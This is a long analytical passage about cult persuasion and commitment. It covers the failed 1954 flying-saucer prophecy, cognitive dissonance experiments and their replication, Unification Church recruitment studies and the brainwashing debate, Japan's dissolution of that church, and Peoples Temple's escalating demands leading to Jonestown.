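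The group had broken up by then. Martin later taught in California and the Southwest as Sister Thedra, and Kelly reports that none of the twenty-four volumes of her teachings defends the 1954 prophecy or the Christmas message. Lillian Laughead published an article about alien footprints in February 1955 that mentioned neither the prophecy nor the message. The Laugheads did wait for another saucer that May, but a different medium, a friendly rival of Martin's, had predicted it.

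Kelly also finds that Festinger's accounts of the group are inconsistent. *When Prophecy Fails* counts 33 people at the East Lansing meetings and describes only eight as heavily committed. A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger described a group of 25 to 30 people who believed completely in the messages.

### Whether Martin recanted

Kelly says Martin recanted. The Debrief calls her position more nuanced, because she reinterpreted the promised physical rescue as a spiritual one and later stopped giving exact dates. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly focused narrowly on recruiting, and that he would have liked more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to flying saucers after the prophecy failed. Gulyas accepts that the study had ethical problems but does not think they seriously weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance.

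Kelly argues that Martin's later belief in aliens is no evidence that she still believed in the prophecy. The book treats the Millerites, American Christians who expected Christ to return in 1844, as people whose belief had been refuted, and it does not expect them to give up Christianity. Kelly applies the same standard to Martin. This seems right as a criticism of the book, but Martin went on receiving messages from space for the rest of her life, and that matters to the question of how far a failed prediction can change a person. *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985) opens with one of these messages, dated 1985, which warns of raging floods and promises that no harm will come to those who obey. The 1954 prophecy also included a flood and a promise of safety, but the later message gave no date for the flood.

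The evidence that the researchers interfered is strong, because much of it comes from their own notes. Kelly has less evidence for his claim that they knew their conclusions were false. Apart from the sealed box, most of the discrepancies could also have arisen because the researchers sincerely believed their theory and interpreted confused events in its favour.

The psychologist Eddie Harmon-Jones makes another reply in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a column carried by QOSHE, that the theory never predicted that belief would always grow stronger after a failure, or that the effect would last. This saves the theory but somewhat weakens the book, which used a few days' behaviour in Oak Park to explain religions that survived for centuries.

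### How other groups have explained a failure

Melton, a historian of American religion, had rejected the book's thesis about recruiting forty years before Kelly. He pointed out that Martin's group had sought press attention before the flood date as well as after it, and that later researchers did not find the predicted surge of recruiting in other groups. In his view, groups usually respond to a failed prophecy in two ways.

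He calls the first *spiritualization*. Believers decide that the event did take place, but invisibly. In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott, aged 64, announced that she would bear a holy child named Shiloh. Several doctors confirmed the pregnancy, but no child came, and she died soon afterwards. A follower, George Turner, explained that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven, which nobody could refute. Turner then predicted that the child would return in 1820, which people could check, and he lost his credibility when it did not. Laughead's remark about lifted spirits, which Kelly uses as evidence of a retreat, is also a small example of spiritualization.

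The second response is *reaffirmation*, in which members turn to one another and repair the group. After Christ failed to return on 22 October 1844, the Millerite Hiram Edson prayed with the believers who had stayed in his barn in New York State, then set out to comfort other believers. He did not try to convert the public. On the way he concluded that Christ had entered the inner room of a heavenly sanctuary that day instead of coming to earth. The Seventh-day Adventists grew out of this interpretation.

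Both responses appear in a Pentecostal group that Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described in 1962. About 135 members went into fallout shelters on 4 July, expecting a nuclear war, and stayed for 42 days. When they came out, their leader asked whether they had won a victory, and they shouted yes. They reread the prophecies and found that none had predicted an imminent attack. They decided that God had been testing them and using them to warn a sleeping world. They showed no new interest in recruiting.

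Melton concludes that times of testing tend to strengthen religious groups. Kelly disputes this too, in a separate paper, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*. He reports that of five groups Melton offers as survivors, two fell apart at once, one lost many members, and the fate of another cannot be checked. Surviving groups leave archives and descendants for historians to study, but a group that breaks up in a week usually leaves nothing. The two responses Melton describes are therefore a good account of how groups survive, but his cases cannot show how often they do.

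### The one-dollar lie and the embarrassing test

Experiments that did not depend on Martin's group soon supported the theory of dissonance. Festinger and James Carlsmith published the best-known one in 1959. Male students at Stanford spent half an hour filling and emptying a tray of spools, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was really his accomplice, that the tasks had been enjoyable. Later an interviewer asked every student to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5.

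| Group (20 students each) | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Told no lie | −0.45 |
| Paid $20 to lie | −0.05 |
| Paid $1 to lie | +1.35 |

The $20 group did not give the highest ratings, which is evidence against the idea that rewards simply make people like what they are rewarded for. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, so those students had little dissonance to reduce. A student who had lied for $1 could not explain the lie that way, but he could ease his discomfort by deciding that the pegs had been quite interesting.

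The same reasoning suggests that heavy pressure should produce compliance without changing people's beliefs much, because a prisoner in chains knows why he is confessing. A group that gets the same behaviour with very little pressure should change its members more. If so, the method used by the leaders of Heaven's Gate, who seldom gave direct orders, would have been more effective than that of Dr. Vincent's judge.

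Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, also in 1959, studied *effort justification*, the tendency to value something more because it was hard to get. They invited 63 college women to join a discussion group about sex. A third of them first had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to the male experimenter, a third read out milder words, and the rest took no test. All then listened to a recording about the sexual behaviour of animals, made as dull as possible, which they thought was a live meeting of the group. The women who had taken the embarrassing test gave the discussion an average total score of 97.6, compared with 81.8 after the mild test and 80.2 after none.

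An article excerpted by the Association for Psychological Science attributes such results to what people notice. People who have suffered to join a boring group look for whatever is good in it and overlook the rest, while those who got in easily can see that it is boring. In a high-control group, each sacrifice would therefore make members more willing to make another. But the women in the experiment had endured only a few minutes of embarrassment and heard one recording, so the study cannot show how long the effect lasts or whether more dull meetings would weaken it.

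### Thirty-nine laboratories

Later researchers mostly varied how much choice students had, instead of how much they were paid, as Festinger and Carlsmith had done. They ask students to write an essay against their own opinion, stressing to some that they are free to refuse and simply telling others to write it. The theory predicts that those who feel free will move further towards the essay's position, because they cannot blame anyone else for what they wrote. Psychologists call this design *induced compliance*.

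Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested the prediction on 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their design on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had found a very large effect with only ten people in each group. Two groups of students wrote an essay that, in most laboratories, argued for higher tuition fees. One group was reminded that they were free to refuse, and the other was told to write it. A third group freely wrote about something neutral. Nearly all the laboratories had measured students' opinions at least a week earlier.

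Students who argued for the unwelcome policy ended up more favourable to it than those who wrote a neutral essay. But the main test of the theory was the difference between students given a free choice and those given instructions, and that difference was not significant. The simpler explanation that students may persuade themselves by thinking of good arguments for higher fees, without feeling any discomfort, fits the results about as well.

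Harmon-Jones objects that even the students who wrote on instruction reported feeling fairly free, so the two groups differed too little for a fair test. Two reanalyses of the data found that students who felt freer changed their opinions more. The criticism of the method is reasonable, but the correlation does not show that feeling free caused the change, since students who minded the policy less may also have felt less pressured. He adds that only one of the two studies in the 1983 article had found the effect. That makes the article a poor choice for a replication and the original evidence look weaker.

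He also cites a 2025 study in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4o gave opinions closer to an essay it had just written, especially when the instructions offered it a choice about what to write. Harmon-Jones suggests that this may be the best proof of the human effect, because the model learned the tendency from people. But its training text probably also included many textbook descriptions of dissonance, so it could have learned the pattern from psychologists' claims about people.

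The replication did not vary payments or effort, and it is not direct evidence about failed prophecies. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on it, turns to research on military conscription and fraternity hazing, which demand much more of people than laboratory experiments do. The replication does suggest that getting people to write arguments for a position they reject, as the Chinese did with American prisoners in Korea, can shift their opinions somewhat, whether or not they feel free to refuse.

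### Within reach of other people

Martin's followers heard from outsiders constantly. Most of them went home after meetings to families and neighbours who did not share their beliefs. Newspapers mocked the prophecy, and local children gathered outside the house on Christmas Day to shout "Blast off". One new follower, called Manya in the book, went out for a drink with her boyfriend after the first missed appointment and never came back. She had very little to lose by leaving. Laughead, who had much more to lose, stayed with Martin for years.

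Outside contact did not always weaken belief. In his speech to Riecken, Laughead compared the press to the people who crucified Jesus and called his own treatment "part of the pattern". He had come to treat mockery as evidence for his beliefs, as the followers of Nguyen's imaginary cult leader do. The missing flood was harder to explain this way, because everyone could see that the street was dry. A young member said that she and others her age felt let down, but Martin still maintained that aliens had been hiding among the onlookers on Christmas Eve.

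The researchers prevented some outside intervention in the group. Before the flood date, Laughead's sister asked for someone to check on his children. When a psychologist from the university visited, Liz Williams told her about the secret study and asked her to stop. A senior colleague then told the psychologist to drop the case. A probate court still took charge of Laughead's youngest daughter after an accusation that he was insane, and Martin left Chicago under threat of committal to a mental hospital.

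This makes the group's end harder to interpret. Festinger and his colleagues blamed the legal trouble and thought the belief might otherwise have spread. Kelly thinks members had stopped believing. Each explanation could be true of different members, but this is hard to check once a group's leader has fled. Physical isolation would have removed most of these pressures, as it did when Peoples Temple moved its already committed members to Jonestown. In Oak Park, members who began to doubt could go home and read about the prophecy in the newspaper.

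## The Unification Church's recruitment workshops

Recruiters for the Unification Church invited newcomers to spend a weekend away from home, where members kept them company from morning to night. Sun Myung Moon, a Korean preacher whose followers believe he was the Messiah, founded the church in Seoul in 1954. It became widely known in the West after he toured the United States in the early 1970s. In *The Unification Church*, the sociologist Eileen Barker (2018) describes its Western converts as mostly young, white, well educated and middle class. They gave up promising careers to raise money in the street and married partners Moon had chosen for them, sometimes within hours of meeting them. Outsiders called the converts "Moonies", and many parents decided the church must have brainwashed their children.

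Lifton could interview only people who had already been through thought reform. But two researchers studying the Unification Church in the late 1970s could follow people from their first workshop onwards, including those who never came back.

### From a first dinner to full-time membership

Members approached young people in public places and invited them to a local centre. Around San Francisco, they usually hid what they were recruiting for, according to the psychiatrist Marc Galanter. The New York Review of Books describes one recruit there, Chris, whose first contact was a dinner with a group known as the Family. He had to prove himself sincere and obedient before he could join the members who were allowed to know the group's belief that Moon was a new Messiah sent by God.

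At the weekend workshop, members controlled whom guests talked to and what they talked about. Galanter observed one workshop where the leaders discouraged conversation that strayed from the day's theme and put enough members in each small group to suppress disagreement, often before anyone voiced it. According to The Spectator (1984), hosts never left guests alone and complimented them constantly. Someone in Liverpool told Barker that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". At Camp K, a workshop site in northern California, members asked guests to recount their dreams before breakfast, then interpreted them.

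The church's main teachings come from a book called *Divine Principle*. According to the book, Adam and Eve fell by misusing sexual love, and Jesus was killed before he could marry and found a family centred on God. It then draws parallels between periods of history and concludes that a new Messiah would be born in Korea between 1917 and 1930. Moon was born in 1920, so an attentive guest could infer that he was the Messiah.

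In *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (1984), the anthropologist Geri-Ann Galanti describes spending three days at Camp K under a false identity. She expected brainwashing and saw none, but the members' subtle ways of drawing people in affected her strongly. Another visitor, who loathed the church's right-wing politics, spent a week at its seminary in Barrytown, New York, and after two days was doubting beliefs held since the age of thirteen. Two people's reports of their own feelings are weak evidence, though both were wary when they arrived.

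Guests who wanted to continue attended further workshops. Six weeks after his first dinner, Chris was a full-time member selling flowers in Berkeley. He told buyers that the money was for "deprived children", but it went into Moon's bank accounts. He had learned the doctrine of "heavenly deception", which permitted lying to outsiders for God's sake.

By this stage the church controlled most of a member's life. In *Living Divine Principle*, Barker describes members working sixteen or more hours a day without pay or holidays. They saw outsiders as satanic and might feel obliged to report one another's doubts to the leaders. Commitment escalated from a dinner to a weekend to a career, but a guest could go home at any stage.

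### Following a thousand guests

Barker began her study after Matthew, a member with a history degree from Cambridge, came looking for her at the London School of Economics. He worried that another sociologist was about to give a paper on the church based only on press reports and the account of one disaffected former member. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) recalls that it then took her about two years to get acceptable terms. She wanted independent funding, which the Social Science Research Council provided, and a complete list of British members so she could choose interviewees at random. The church feared that the list might reach the kidnappers some parents were hiring. It eventually gave her everyone's dates of birth and joining, but only incomplete names.

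Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time, and gave questionnaires to members and control groups. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists her samples as 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend one. Guests who did not join are a particularly useful comparison because they had been through the same weekend as those who did.

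For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), Barker tracked more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. According to the Spectator's review of the book, 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. A summary quoted in Wikipedia's article on the book puts full-time membership after one year at 5%.

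Galanter followed 104 guests in the United States at around the same time. After the first two-day workshop, 71% dropped out. Those who stayed felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. In the end, 9% of the original guests joined. The table applies both sets of percentages to 1,000 guests.

| Stage | Barker, London area | Galanter, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Came to a first workshop | 1,000 | 1,000 |
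| Chose to continue after it | not given | 290 |
| Joined | 100 | 90 |
| Full-time members one year later | 50 | not given |
| Full-time members two years later | 40 | not given |

Figures for how many guests joined vary with how people count joining. One account of Barker's study gives 8% for those who joined for more than a week, while Wikipedia's summary gives only "fewer than 25%". By either count, a large majority of guests resisted.

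The workshop guests were a small and unusually willing group. According to the same summary, fewer than one in 200 of those who visited a church centre were still in the movement two years later. If 40 members are fewer than one in 200 of the visitors, the 1,000 workshop guests came from more than 8,000 visitors. The church therefore stayed small. Barker estimates that it never had more than a few thousand members in the West during the late 1970s and 1980s, although both the church and its opponents claimed far more.

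The workshops' 4% recruitment rate is higher than the rate at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, where about 1% of the audience came forward. The difference is not surprising, because workshop guests had already chosen to give up a weekend, while a rally is open to anyone who is curious for an evening. Some critics of the church use the same comparison to argue that 4% is remarkably high for a weekend. The church did ask for much more than Graham, since the people who came forward at his rallies then went back to their families and jobs.

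### What distinguished the people who joined

Galanter's most informative comparison is between the joiners and the guests who went on to further workshops but then left. The two groups accepted the church's beliefs to the same degree and felt equally close to its members, but the joiners had weaker personal ties outside the church.

Accepting the doctrine was therefore not enough to make someone join. Friends and relatives outside the group may have corrected what guests were told, or guests may simply not have wanted to lose them. Galanter's percentages do not distinguish between these explanations, and 9% of 104 guests is only nine people.

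Barker's research also suggests that joiners partly selected themselves. The church offered them something they felt was missing from their lives, or that members could easily lead them to feel was missing. What was missing varied from person to person, but she thinks many observers overlooked the appeal of the religious teaching itself. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, also reports that psychological tests comparing converts with the general population had produced little evidence that converts were abnormally weak.

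Self-selection and persuasion can both lead guests to join, and the overall rate of joining is not enough to determine how much each contributed. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 guests join. The workshop may have persuaded the 100 guests who were lonely and searching for a purpose, and nobody else. Every guest may instead have had the same 10% chance of giving in, or 100 guests may have made up their minds before they arrived and the lectures changed nothing. The last possibility is hard to believe where recruiters hid the church's identity, because guests could not have already decided to join a church if they did not know they were dealing with one.

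An experiment could separate these possibilities by inviting randomly chosen applicants and making the rest wait. Barker and Galanter observed people who had chosen to come, so they can describe who joined but cannot measure how many would have joined without a workshop.

### The argument over brainwashing

Margaret Singer, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, became the best-known defender of the view that groups like the Unification Church overrode their recruits' choices. She and the sociologist Richard Ofshe held that persuasion could overcome free will without physical force. Deception strengthens their case, because a guest who does not know who is hosting her cannot ask the right questions or look up what critics have written. By the time she learns who Moon is, most of her friends may be members.

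Barker's figures are strong evidence against any claim that the workshops were irresistible. They are weaker evidence against the argument from deception, because people may refuse an invitation for many reasons without ever discovering the lie. The London workshops may also have been milder than those in California. The camp at Boonville, north of San Francisco, had a reputation for systematic and relatively effective recruiting, and some British members thought their American counterparts were fanatics. The American guests Galanter studied joined at almost the same rate as Barker's, but he distinguished recruiting in the Bay Area from recruiting elsewhere.

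Barker also criticised the evidence for the brainwashing theory. Its supporters had seldom studied current members and relied instead on former members, especially people who had been through "deprogramming", in which someone hired by the parents kidnapped a convert and held him until he renounced his faith. Former members who had left voluntarily were much less hostile to the church.

Deprogramming may have changed how people described their membership, since it also cut them off from others and pressed them to adopt a new view of their past. But these former members may have had more to complain about to begin with, if parents were more likely to pay for deprogramming when the church had treated their child badly. Barker adds that people's accounts of both joining and leaving become more selective over time, so contented members' accounts are not neutral either.

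The sociologist James Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, asks who benefits from the theory. If a recruit was brainwashed, only the group is to blame, not the recruit or his parents. The theory also gives rival churches and some therapists an argument against the group. Thomas Robbins, who often wrote with the psychologist Dick Anthony, similarly argues in *Constructing Cultist "Mind Control"* that talk of mind control hides a deeper conflict between the new movements and established institutions.

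These are good reasons to be cautious about the theory's supporters, but a theory can be useful to them and still be true. Critics could point to the sociologists' interests too, since the Unification Church paid for academic conferences and Barker publicly defended attending them. Her research money came from elsewhere, and other scholars can check her figures, so her attendance is a weak reason to reject her results.

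Members told Barker that they had joined without any outside pressure. She found this as unlikely as the idea that the church had controlled them completely, and she wanted to know how the person and the setting had together led to the decision.

### The psychologists' association and the Fishman ruling

In the mid-1980s the American Psychological Association asked Singer to lead a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. The task force wrote that many of these methods were highly manipulative, though often subtly so, and that people harmed by them often ended up seeing psychologists. Its report also covered some psychotherapies and commercial self-improvement courses.

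At first, most members of the board that had commissioned the report thought it was good, although some had mixed feelings about its narrow scope, as Thomas (1986) told the task force in *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986*. The board then sought reviews from two of its own members and two outside psychologists.

Both outside reviewers criticized the report severely. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi of the University of Haifa had no sympathy for Moon, but he thought psychologists knew little about techniques of persuasion and should admit it, and he said that "brainwashing" explained nothing. Jeffrey Fisher of the University of Connecticut complained that the task force drew strong conclusions from newspaper stories and from people who had chosen to come forward, though he acknowledged that its job was extremely difficult because the field had no good data.

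On 11 May 1987 the board refused to accept the report. In its memorandum, the American Psychological Association (1987) told the task force that its work lacked "the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" that the association required. The board added that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue. Some opponents of the brainwashing theory later attributed to the board a conclusion that is not in the memorandum. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* quotes a report presented at a 1997 press conference in Washington, according to which the board had concluded that mind-control theories were not part of accepted psychological science.

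The association had meanwhile become involved in *Molko*, a lawsuit by two former members against the Unification Church in California. The trial court had excluded Singer's testimony, and in February 1987 the APA joined a brief arguing that the court was right because her theory was not a meaningful scientific concept. The American Psychological Association (1989) later explained that its directors narrowly voted to withdraw from the brief that spring, partly to wait until the board had dealt with the task force's report. Neither the withdrawal nor the board's memorandum was a judgment on whether Singer was right.

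The most influential American ruling on the theory, *United States v. Fishman* (1990), concerned the Church of Scientology. Steven Fishman, charged with mail fraud, pleaded insanity and wanted Singer and Ofshe to testify that Scientology had influenced his state of mind through thought reform. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had to decide whether psychologists and sociologists generally accepted the theory. Both sides submitted about the same number of statements from reputable experts. Judge Jensen concluded that the theory was not generally accepted and excluded it, along with all of Ofshe's testimony. Singer could still describe her examination of Fishman and give an opinion on his sanity, as long as she did not base it on thought reform.

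Jensen compared a mugger with a harmless beggar. Almost everyone hands money to a man with a knife, so we can infer that the knife is coercive. People respond to a beggar in different ways, and scientists had no agreed way to tell whether he had overcome anyone's will. On this reasoning, the workshops were much more like the beggar than the mugger, given Barker's figure of 90%.

The ruling is good evidence of how divided the experts were in 1990, but it does not settle whether the theory is true, because Jensen was applying a legal standard that excludes theories until a field generally accepts them. He wrongly dated the APA's rejection of Singer's report to October 1988, about seventeen months after the board's memorandum. This does not affect his argument, since the board had rejected the report by either date.

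### The people who stayed

The claim that the church captured people's values is mainly about the 40 or so guests in every 1,000 who stayed. The 900 who never joined are weak evidence against it, because the church could have transformed the few who stayed while failing with everyone else. The sociologist Stephen Kent suggested that brainwashing helps groups keep members but not recruit them, and Benjamin Zablocki took up the distinction in a 1998 paper on exit costs. If they are right, researchers who study first weekends are looking for the effect too early.

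Singer's most disturbing examples also concern long-standing members. *The process of brainwashing* describes parents in a West Virginia group whose small son had hit or pushed the leader's grandchild. The leader said that nobody would go to heaven unless the boy apologised. His father beat him for more than two and a half hours while his mother was in the room, and the boy died. Singer testified about how the leader had slowly gained control of her followers. Workshop conversion rates have no bearing on such a case. However, the parents may have acted from terror for their family's salvation, which would be a change in belief more than in values.

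The limited evidence about committed Unification Church members is mixed. One former student at its seminary recalled studying from midnight until four because her other duties filled the day. She thought it shameful even to think a complaint. When one occurred to her, she was supposed to suppress it and feel grateful that "Father" (Moon) had saved her. This is closer to value capture than to compliance, although she wrote about it after leaving.

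Forced deprogramming took members out of the group and exposed them to its critics, but it was an imperfect test of their attachment to it. In a survey of 94 parents of converts to various groups, 37% of forced deprogrammings ended with the convert going back, at least for a time. This suggests many had a real attachment to the group, but being kidnapped by their parents also gave them a reason to go back. Barker observed that some returned more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their families. The parents had answered a questionnaire in a newsletter read mostly by people worried about cults, so they were not a typical sample.

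The clearest evidence against lasting capture is how many people left without being forced. By the table's rounded figures, half of Barker's joiners were no longer full-time members after one year, and a fifth of those remaining left during the second. Departures may have slowed because the church's hold on members tightened over time, or because the least committed people left early, as in Heaven's Gate. Counting the remaining members can't distinguish between these explanations, but measuring the same members' values repeatedly would help.

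Many joiners were also already looking for something like what the church offered. A young man who already wanted to serve God, and now does so by selling flowers for Moon, may have changed his beliefs about God's plan more than his values. If he has also come to think that lying to customers is holy, the church has changed what he counts as serving God, which would be application capture in Nguyen's sense. It is hard to say how much he has changed without knowing what he thought about lying before the first dinner.

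Unlike recruits, children born into the church did not choose to join. Barker found that a large majority of the first cohort of these children had left, so even an upbringing inside the church was usually not enough to keep people there. Their leaving does not show which of the church's values they kept.

### The Japanese dissolution case

Japanese courts have examined what the church (now formally the Family Federation for World Peace and Unification) asked of people over several decades. In July 2022 a man shot and killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe. He said he resented his mother's large donations to the church, with which he associated Abe's family. The killing drew attention to the church's fundraising, and in October 2023 the government asked a court to dissolve the church.

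The Tokyo District Court ordered the church's dissolution in March 2025. It found that the church had taken about ¥20.4 billion from victims over roughly forty years. Qazinform's *Japan court backs dissolution of Unification Church* reports more than 1,500 victims. The Japan News' *Tokyo High Court Upholds Unification Church Dissolution Order; Liquification Process to Begin* (2026) reports that the district court also found that complaints had continued after the church promised in 2009 to obey the rules. The church objected that about ¥18.6 billion of the total came from private and court-mediated settlements. It also said it had recently agreed to pay former followers and others more than ¥3.9 billion and had set up a compensation committee of outsiders.

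The dissolution order took effect on 4 March 2026, when the Tokyo High Court upheld it. The judges called the followers' illegal acts "extremely malicious" and did not expect the church to act effectively against them on its own. On 22 June the Supreme Court rejected the church's last appeal, as Jiji Press reports in *Japan Top Court Finalizes Dissolution Order for Unification Church*. All four justices agreed that the order did not violate freedom of religion. According to *La Cour suprême confirme la dissolution de la secte Moon au Japon*, they found that the church had been systematically involved in soliciting donations that caused very serious financial and psychological harm. They also thought the practice might continue and saw no other effective way to stop it.

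The Unification Church was the first religious corporation that Japan dissolved for breaches of civil law rather than crimes by its leaders. The courts based the order on unlawful fundraising and the damage it did, so they did not have to decide whether donors had truly come to want to give. The church has lost its tax privileges and its legal status as a religious corporation, and a liquidator is to use its assets to compensate victims. Its followers may still practise their religion in private associations.

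## Peoples Temple and the move to Jonestown

Leaving Jonestown, a jungle settlement in Guyana, was harder than leaving a Unification Church workshop, where a guest could turn down the next invitation and go home. Members of Peoples Temple who had moved to Jonestown needed permission, money and a passport to leave, and the Temple controlled all three. On 18 November 1978, 909 people died there after their leader, Jim Jones, told them to take poison. Five more died in a shooting at the nearby Port Kaituma airstrip and four at the Temple's house in Georgetown, the capital, bringing the total to 918.

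Jones founded the Temple in Indianapolis in 1955. Its congregation had both black and white members, when most American congregations were one or the other. Archie Ijames, a minister and the son of a sharecropper, joined in 1956 because he admired Jones's views on integration, and became assistant pastor. The Temple fed poor people and ran homes for the elderly. In the 1960s Jones predicted a nuclear war and moved the church to Redwood Valley in northern California. It later opened branches in San Francisco and Los Angeles. At its height it had between 3,000 and 5,000 members, though it claimed over 20,000. By then Jones was preaching socialism more than Christianity.

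Many recruits already believed in racial equality and in looking after one another, and the Temple gave them somewhere to practise both. But the Temple itself never fully practised racial equality. Most members were black, yet Ijames was the only black minister Jones allowed to preach, and most of Jones's closest aides were white.

### From meetings to rehearsals

The Temple's demands grew over about ten years. The steps overlapped, and not every member took all of them.

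| Step | What the Temple asked for | What refusing would have cost |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Several meetings a week, often late into the night, and unpaid work | Criticism from friends in the church |
| Donations | A quarter of a member's income, or more | Public shaming for selfishness |
| Property | Houses, savings and wages, in return for communal housing and care | Trust and standing; those who agreed had no home to go back to |
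| Signed confessions | Statements admitting to crimes the member had not committed, or signed blank sheets | Suspicion of disloyalty; those who signed risked disgrace if they left |
| Public punishment | Accepting criticism and beatings in front of the congregation, and watching others receive them | A harsher punishment, or a break with relatives who stayed |
| Emigration | Moving to Guyana | Separation from the family and friends who went |
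| Suicide rehearsals | Declaring a readiness to die, and sometimes drinking what Jones said was poison | The anger of the whole settlement, with armed guards present and no way out |

Much of the evidence about the Californian years comes from people who left and then campaigned against the Temple. Elmer and Deanna Mertle joined in 1969 and gave Jones power of attorney. They left with their five children after their daughter Linda was hit seventy times with a paddle for a minor offence, and they changed their names to void the power of attorney. Timothy Stoen, the Temple's lawyer, had signed a statement that Jones was the father of John, the son of Stoen's wife. Jones may well have been the father, but when Stoen left and tried to get the boy back, the Temple used the statement against him.

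The rehearsals began in California, where Jones once told his inner circle that the wine they had just drunk was poisoned. Deborah Layton, who escaped from Jonestown in May 1978, described a larger rehearsal there in an affidavit that June. Jones told residents that attackers were coming, had them drink what he said was poison, and then said he had been testing their loyalty. Such rehearsals made obedience seem less dangerous the next time, because everyone who obeyed had survived.

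Psychologists have studied a mild form of escalating commitment called *foot in the door*. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns. About 17% agreed when this was the first request, compared with 76% of those who had already accepted a three-inch sign about safe driving. In their other experiment, women who had answered a few questions about soap were more than twice as likely to let a team of men spend two hours going through their cupboards (53% against 22%). These groups had only a few dozen people each. When Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed the research in 1983, they found only a small average effect, and nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite one.

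The foot-in-the-door effect is too small to explain why someone would give away a house. The usual explanation for the effect is that people who grant a small favour come to see themselves as helpful. Temple members may have come to see themselves as devoted, and effort justification, the tendency to value something more after sacrificing for it, may have strengthened that feeling. But a member who had signed over her house would also have been homeless if she left, however she saw herself.

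### The price of leaving

Zablocki (2005) treats exit costs as subjective and suggests measuring them by the bribe it would take to get a member to leave. Someone who would leave for $1,000 has lower exit costs than someone who would refuse anything under $1,000,000. Dick Anthony objected that the concept offered no testable criterion. Zablocki answers that if a member would leave for $10,000 one year but would need $100,000 the next, her exit costs have risen. He admits that emotional and spiritual losses are harder to measure in money.

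Zablocki's theory of brainwashing centers on exit costs, or how hard it is to leave a group. He argues that some groups strip away a member's old identity, get her to imitate the group, and then give her a sense of rebirth. By the end, she panics at the thought of leaving. Once leaving is unthinkable, complying with almost any demand makes sense, in some cases even suicide. He does not claim that she has lost her free will, and compares her with a battered wife, who may be terrified of leaving but still manage to go.

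The bribe is a flawed measure because people can refuse it for very different reasons. A woman who loves her commune and a woman whose children the commune would keep might both turn down a million dollars, but only the first wants to be there. High barriers to leaving can therefore explain why people stayed in Jonestown without showing what they valued.

Zablocki's theory does make a prediction that distinguishes the two women. He defines the purpose of brainwashing as producing a "deployable agent", someone who goes on obeying when nobody is watching, so a successful group should need less surveillance. Jonestown kept its armed guards until the last day, which suggests that Jones did not think he had many such people. But he did have some, since the gunmen who attacked the airstrip drove back to Jonestown even though they were several miles away from him and had weapons and a truck.

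### What isolation added

Most members moved to Guyana in 1977 and 1978, as former members were telling their stories to the American press. Some hoped to build a town without racism. The settlement was in the jungle, about 150 miles from Georgetown. The Temple read the mail and ran the only radio link, and Jones gave residents his own version of the news over loudspeakers. FBI agents later found notes there from residents pleading to be allowed to go home, so some people who appeared loyal in public had told Jones privately that they wanted to leave.

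In November 1978 a congressman, Leo Ryan, came to investigate, with journalists and four members of a group called Concerned Relatives. For one day, any resident who asked could fly out. Howard, Whicker and colleagues' *Q042 Transcript of November 18 Project*, an annotated transcript of the final recording, names fifteen residents who left with Ryan as genuine defectors. Eleven of them belonged to two families, the Parkses and the Bogues. Another eleven residents had slipped into the jungle that morning, including five members of the Evans family and a mother with her young son. Leaving was evidently easier for people whose loved ones were leaving too. Al Simon tried to take his children out with Ryan, but his wife shouted at him not to, and the whole family stayed and died.

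None of the four visiting relatives persuaded anyone in their own families to leave Jonestown. Those who stayed may have done so out of real conviction, or they may not have trusted one congressman, Leo Ryan, to get them out. They would have been right to worry, since the gunmen killed Ryan, three journalists and one of the defectors at the airstrip.

### Christine Miller's objection

That evening Jones gathered the residents in the settlement's pavilion and recorded the meeting. The Jonestown Institute's *Commentary on Q 042* argues that the tape is authentic, because it matches the eyewitness accounts and its speakers refer consistently to details of the day. The tape is incomplete because Jones used a button to pause the recorder, at least 80 times in 44 minutes according to *1978 11 18 Death Tape Q042 Transcript* (1978).

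Jones began by predicting that one of his followers would shoot the pilot of Ryan's plane. He said soldiers would then parachute in and butcher the children, so it was kinder for everyone to die first. He called this a "revolutionary act" and asked anyone who disagreed to speak. Christine Miller, a 60-year-old black woman who had joined in Los Angeles, asked whether it was too late to go to Russia. The Temple had been discussing a move there with Soviet diplomats.

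Jones praised Miller as a good agitator and said he liked to hear both sides. Then he told her that the Russians would no longer want them. When she persisted, he promised to have someone call and ask, though Howard and colleagues found no evidence that anyone did. Miller said that too few people had left to justify twelve hundred others giving up their lives. Jones replied that the plane would come down, and when she doubted this, the crowd shouted that it would. She had no way to check any of these claims.

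She then argued from values, saying that the babies deserved to live. Jones agreed but answered that they deserved peace even more. She said that destroying themselves would let their enemies defeat them, and that everyone had a right to choose their own destiny. Other members then took over much of the argument. Lue Ester Lewis demanded to know why Miller didn't leave. Jim McElvane, the Temple's security chief in San Francisco, who had arrived two days earlier, told her she was alive only because of Jones. When Miller asked Jones to make Lewis sit down, he told her it was "not proper to tell the leader what to do".

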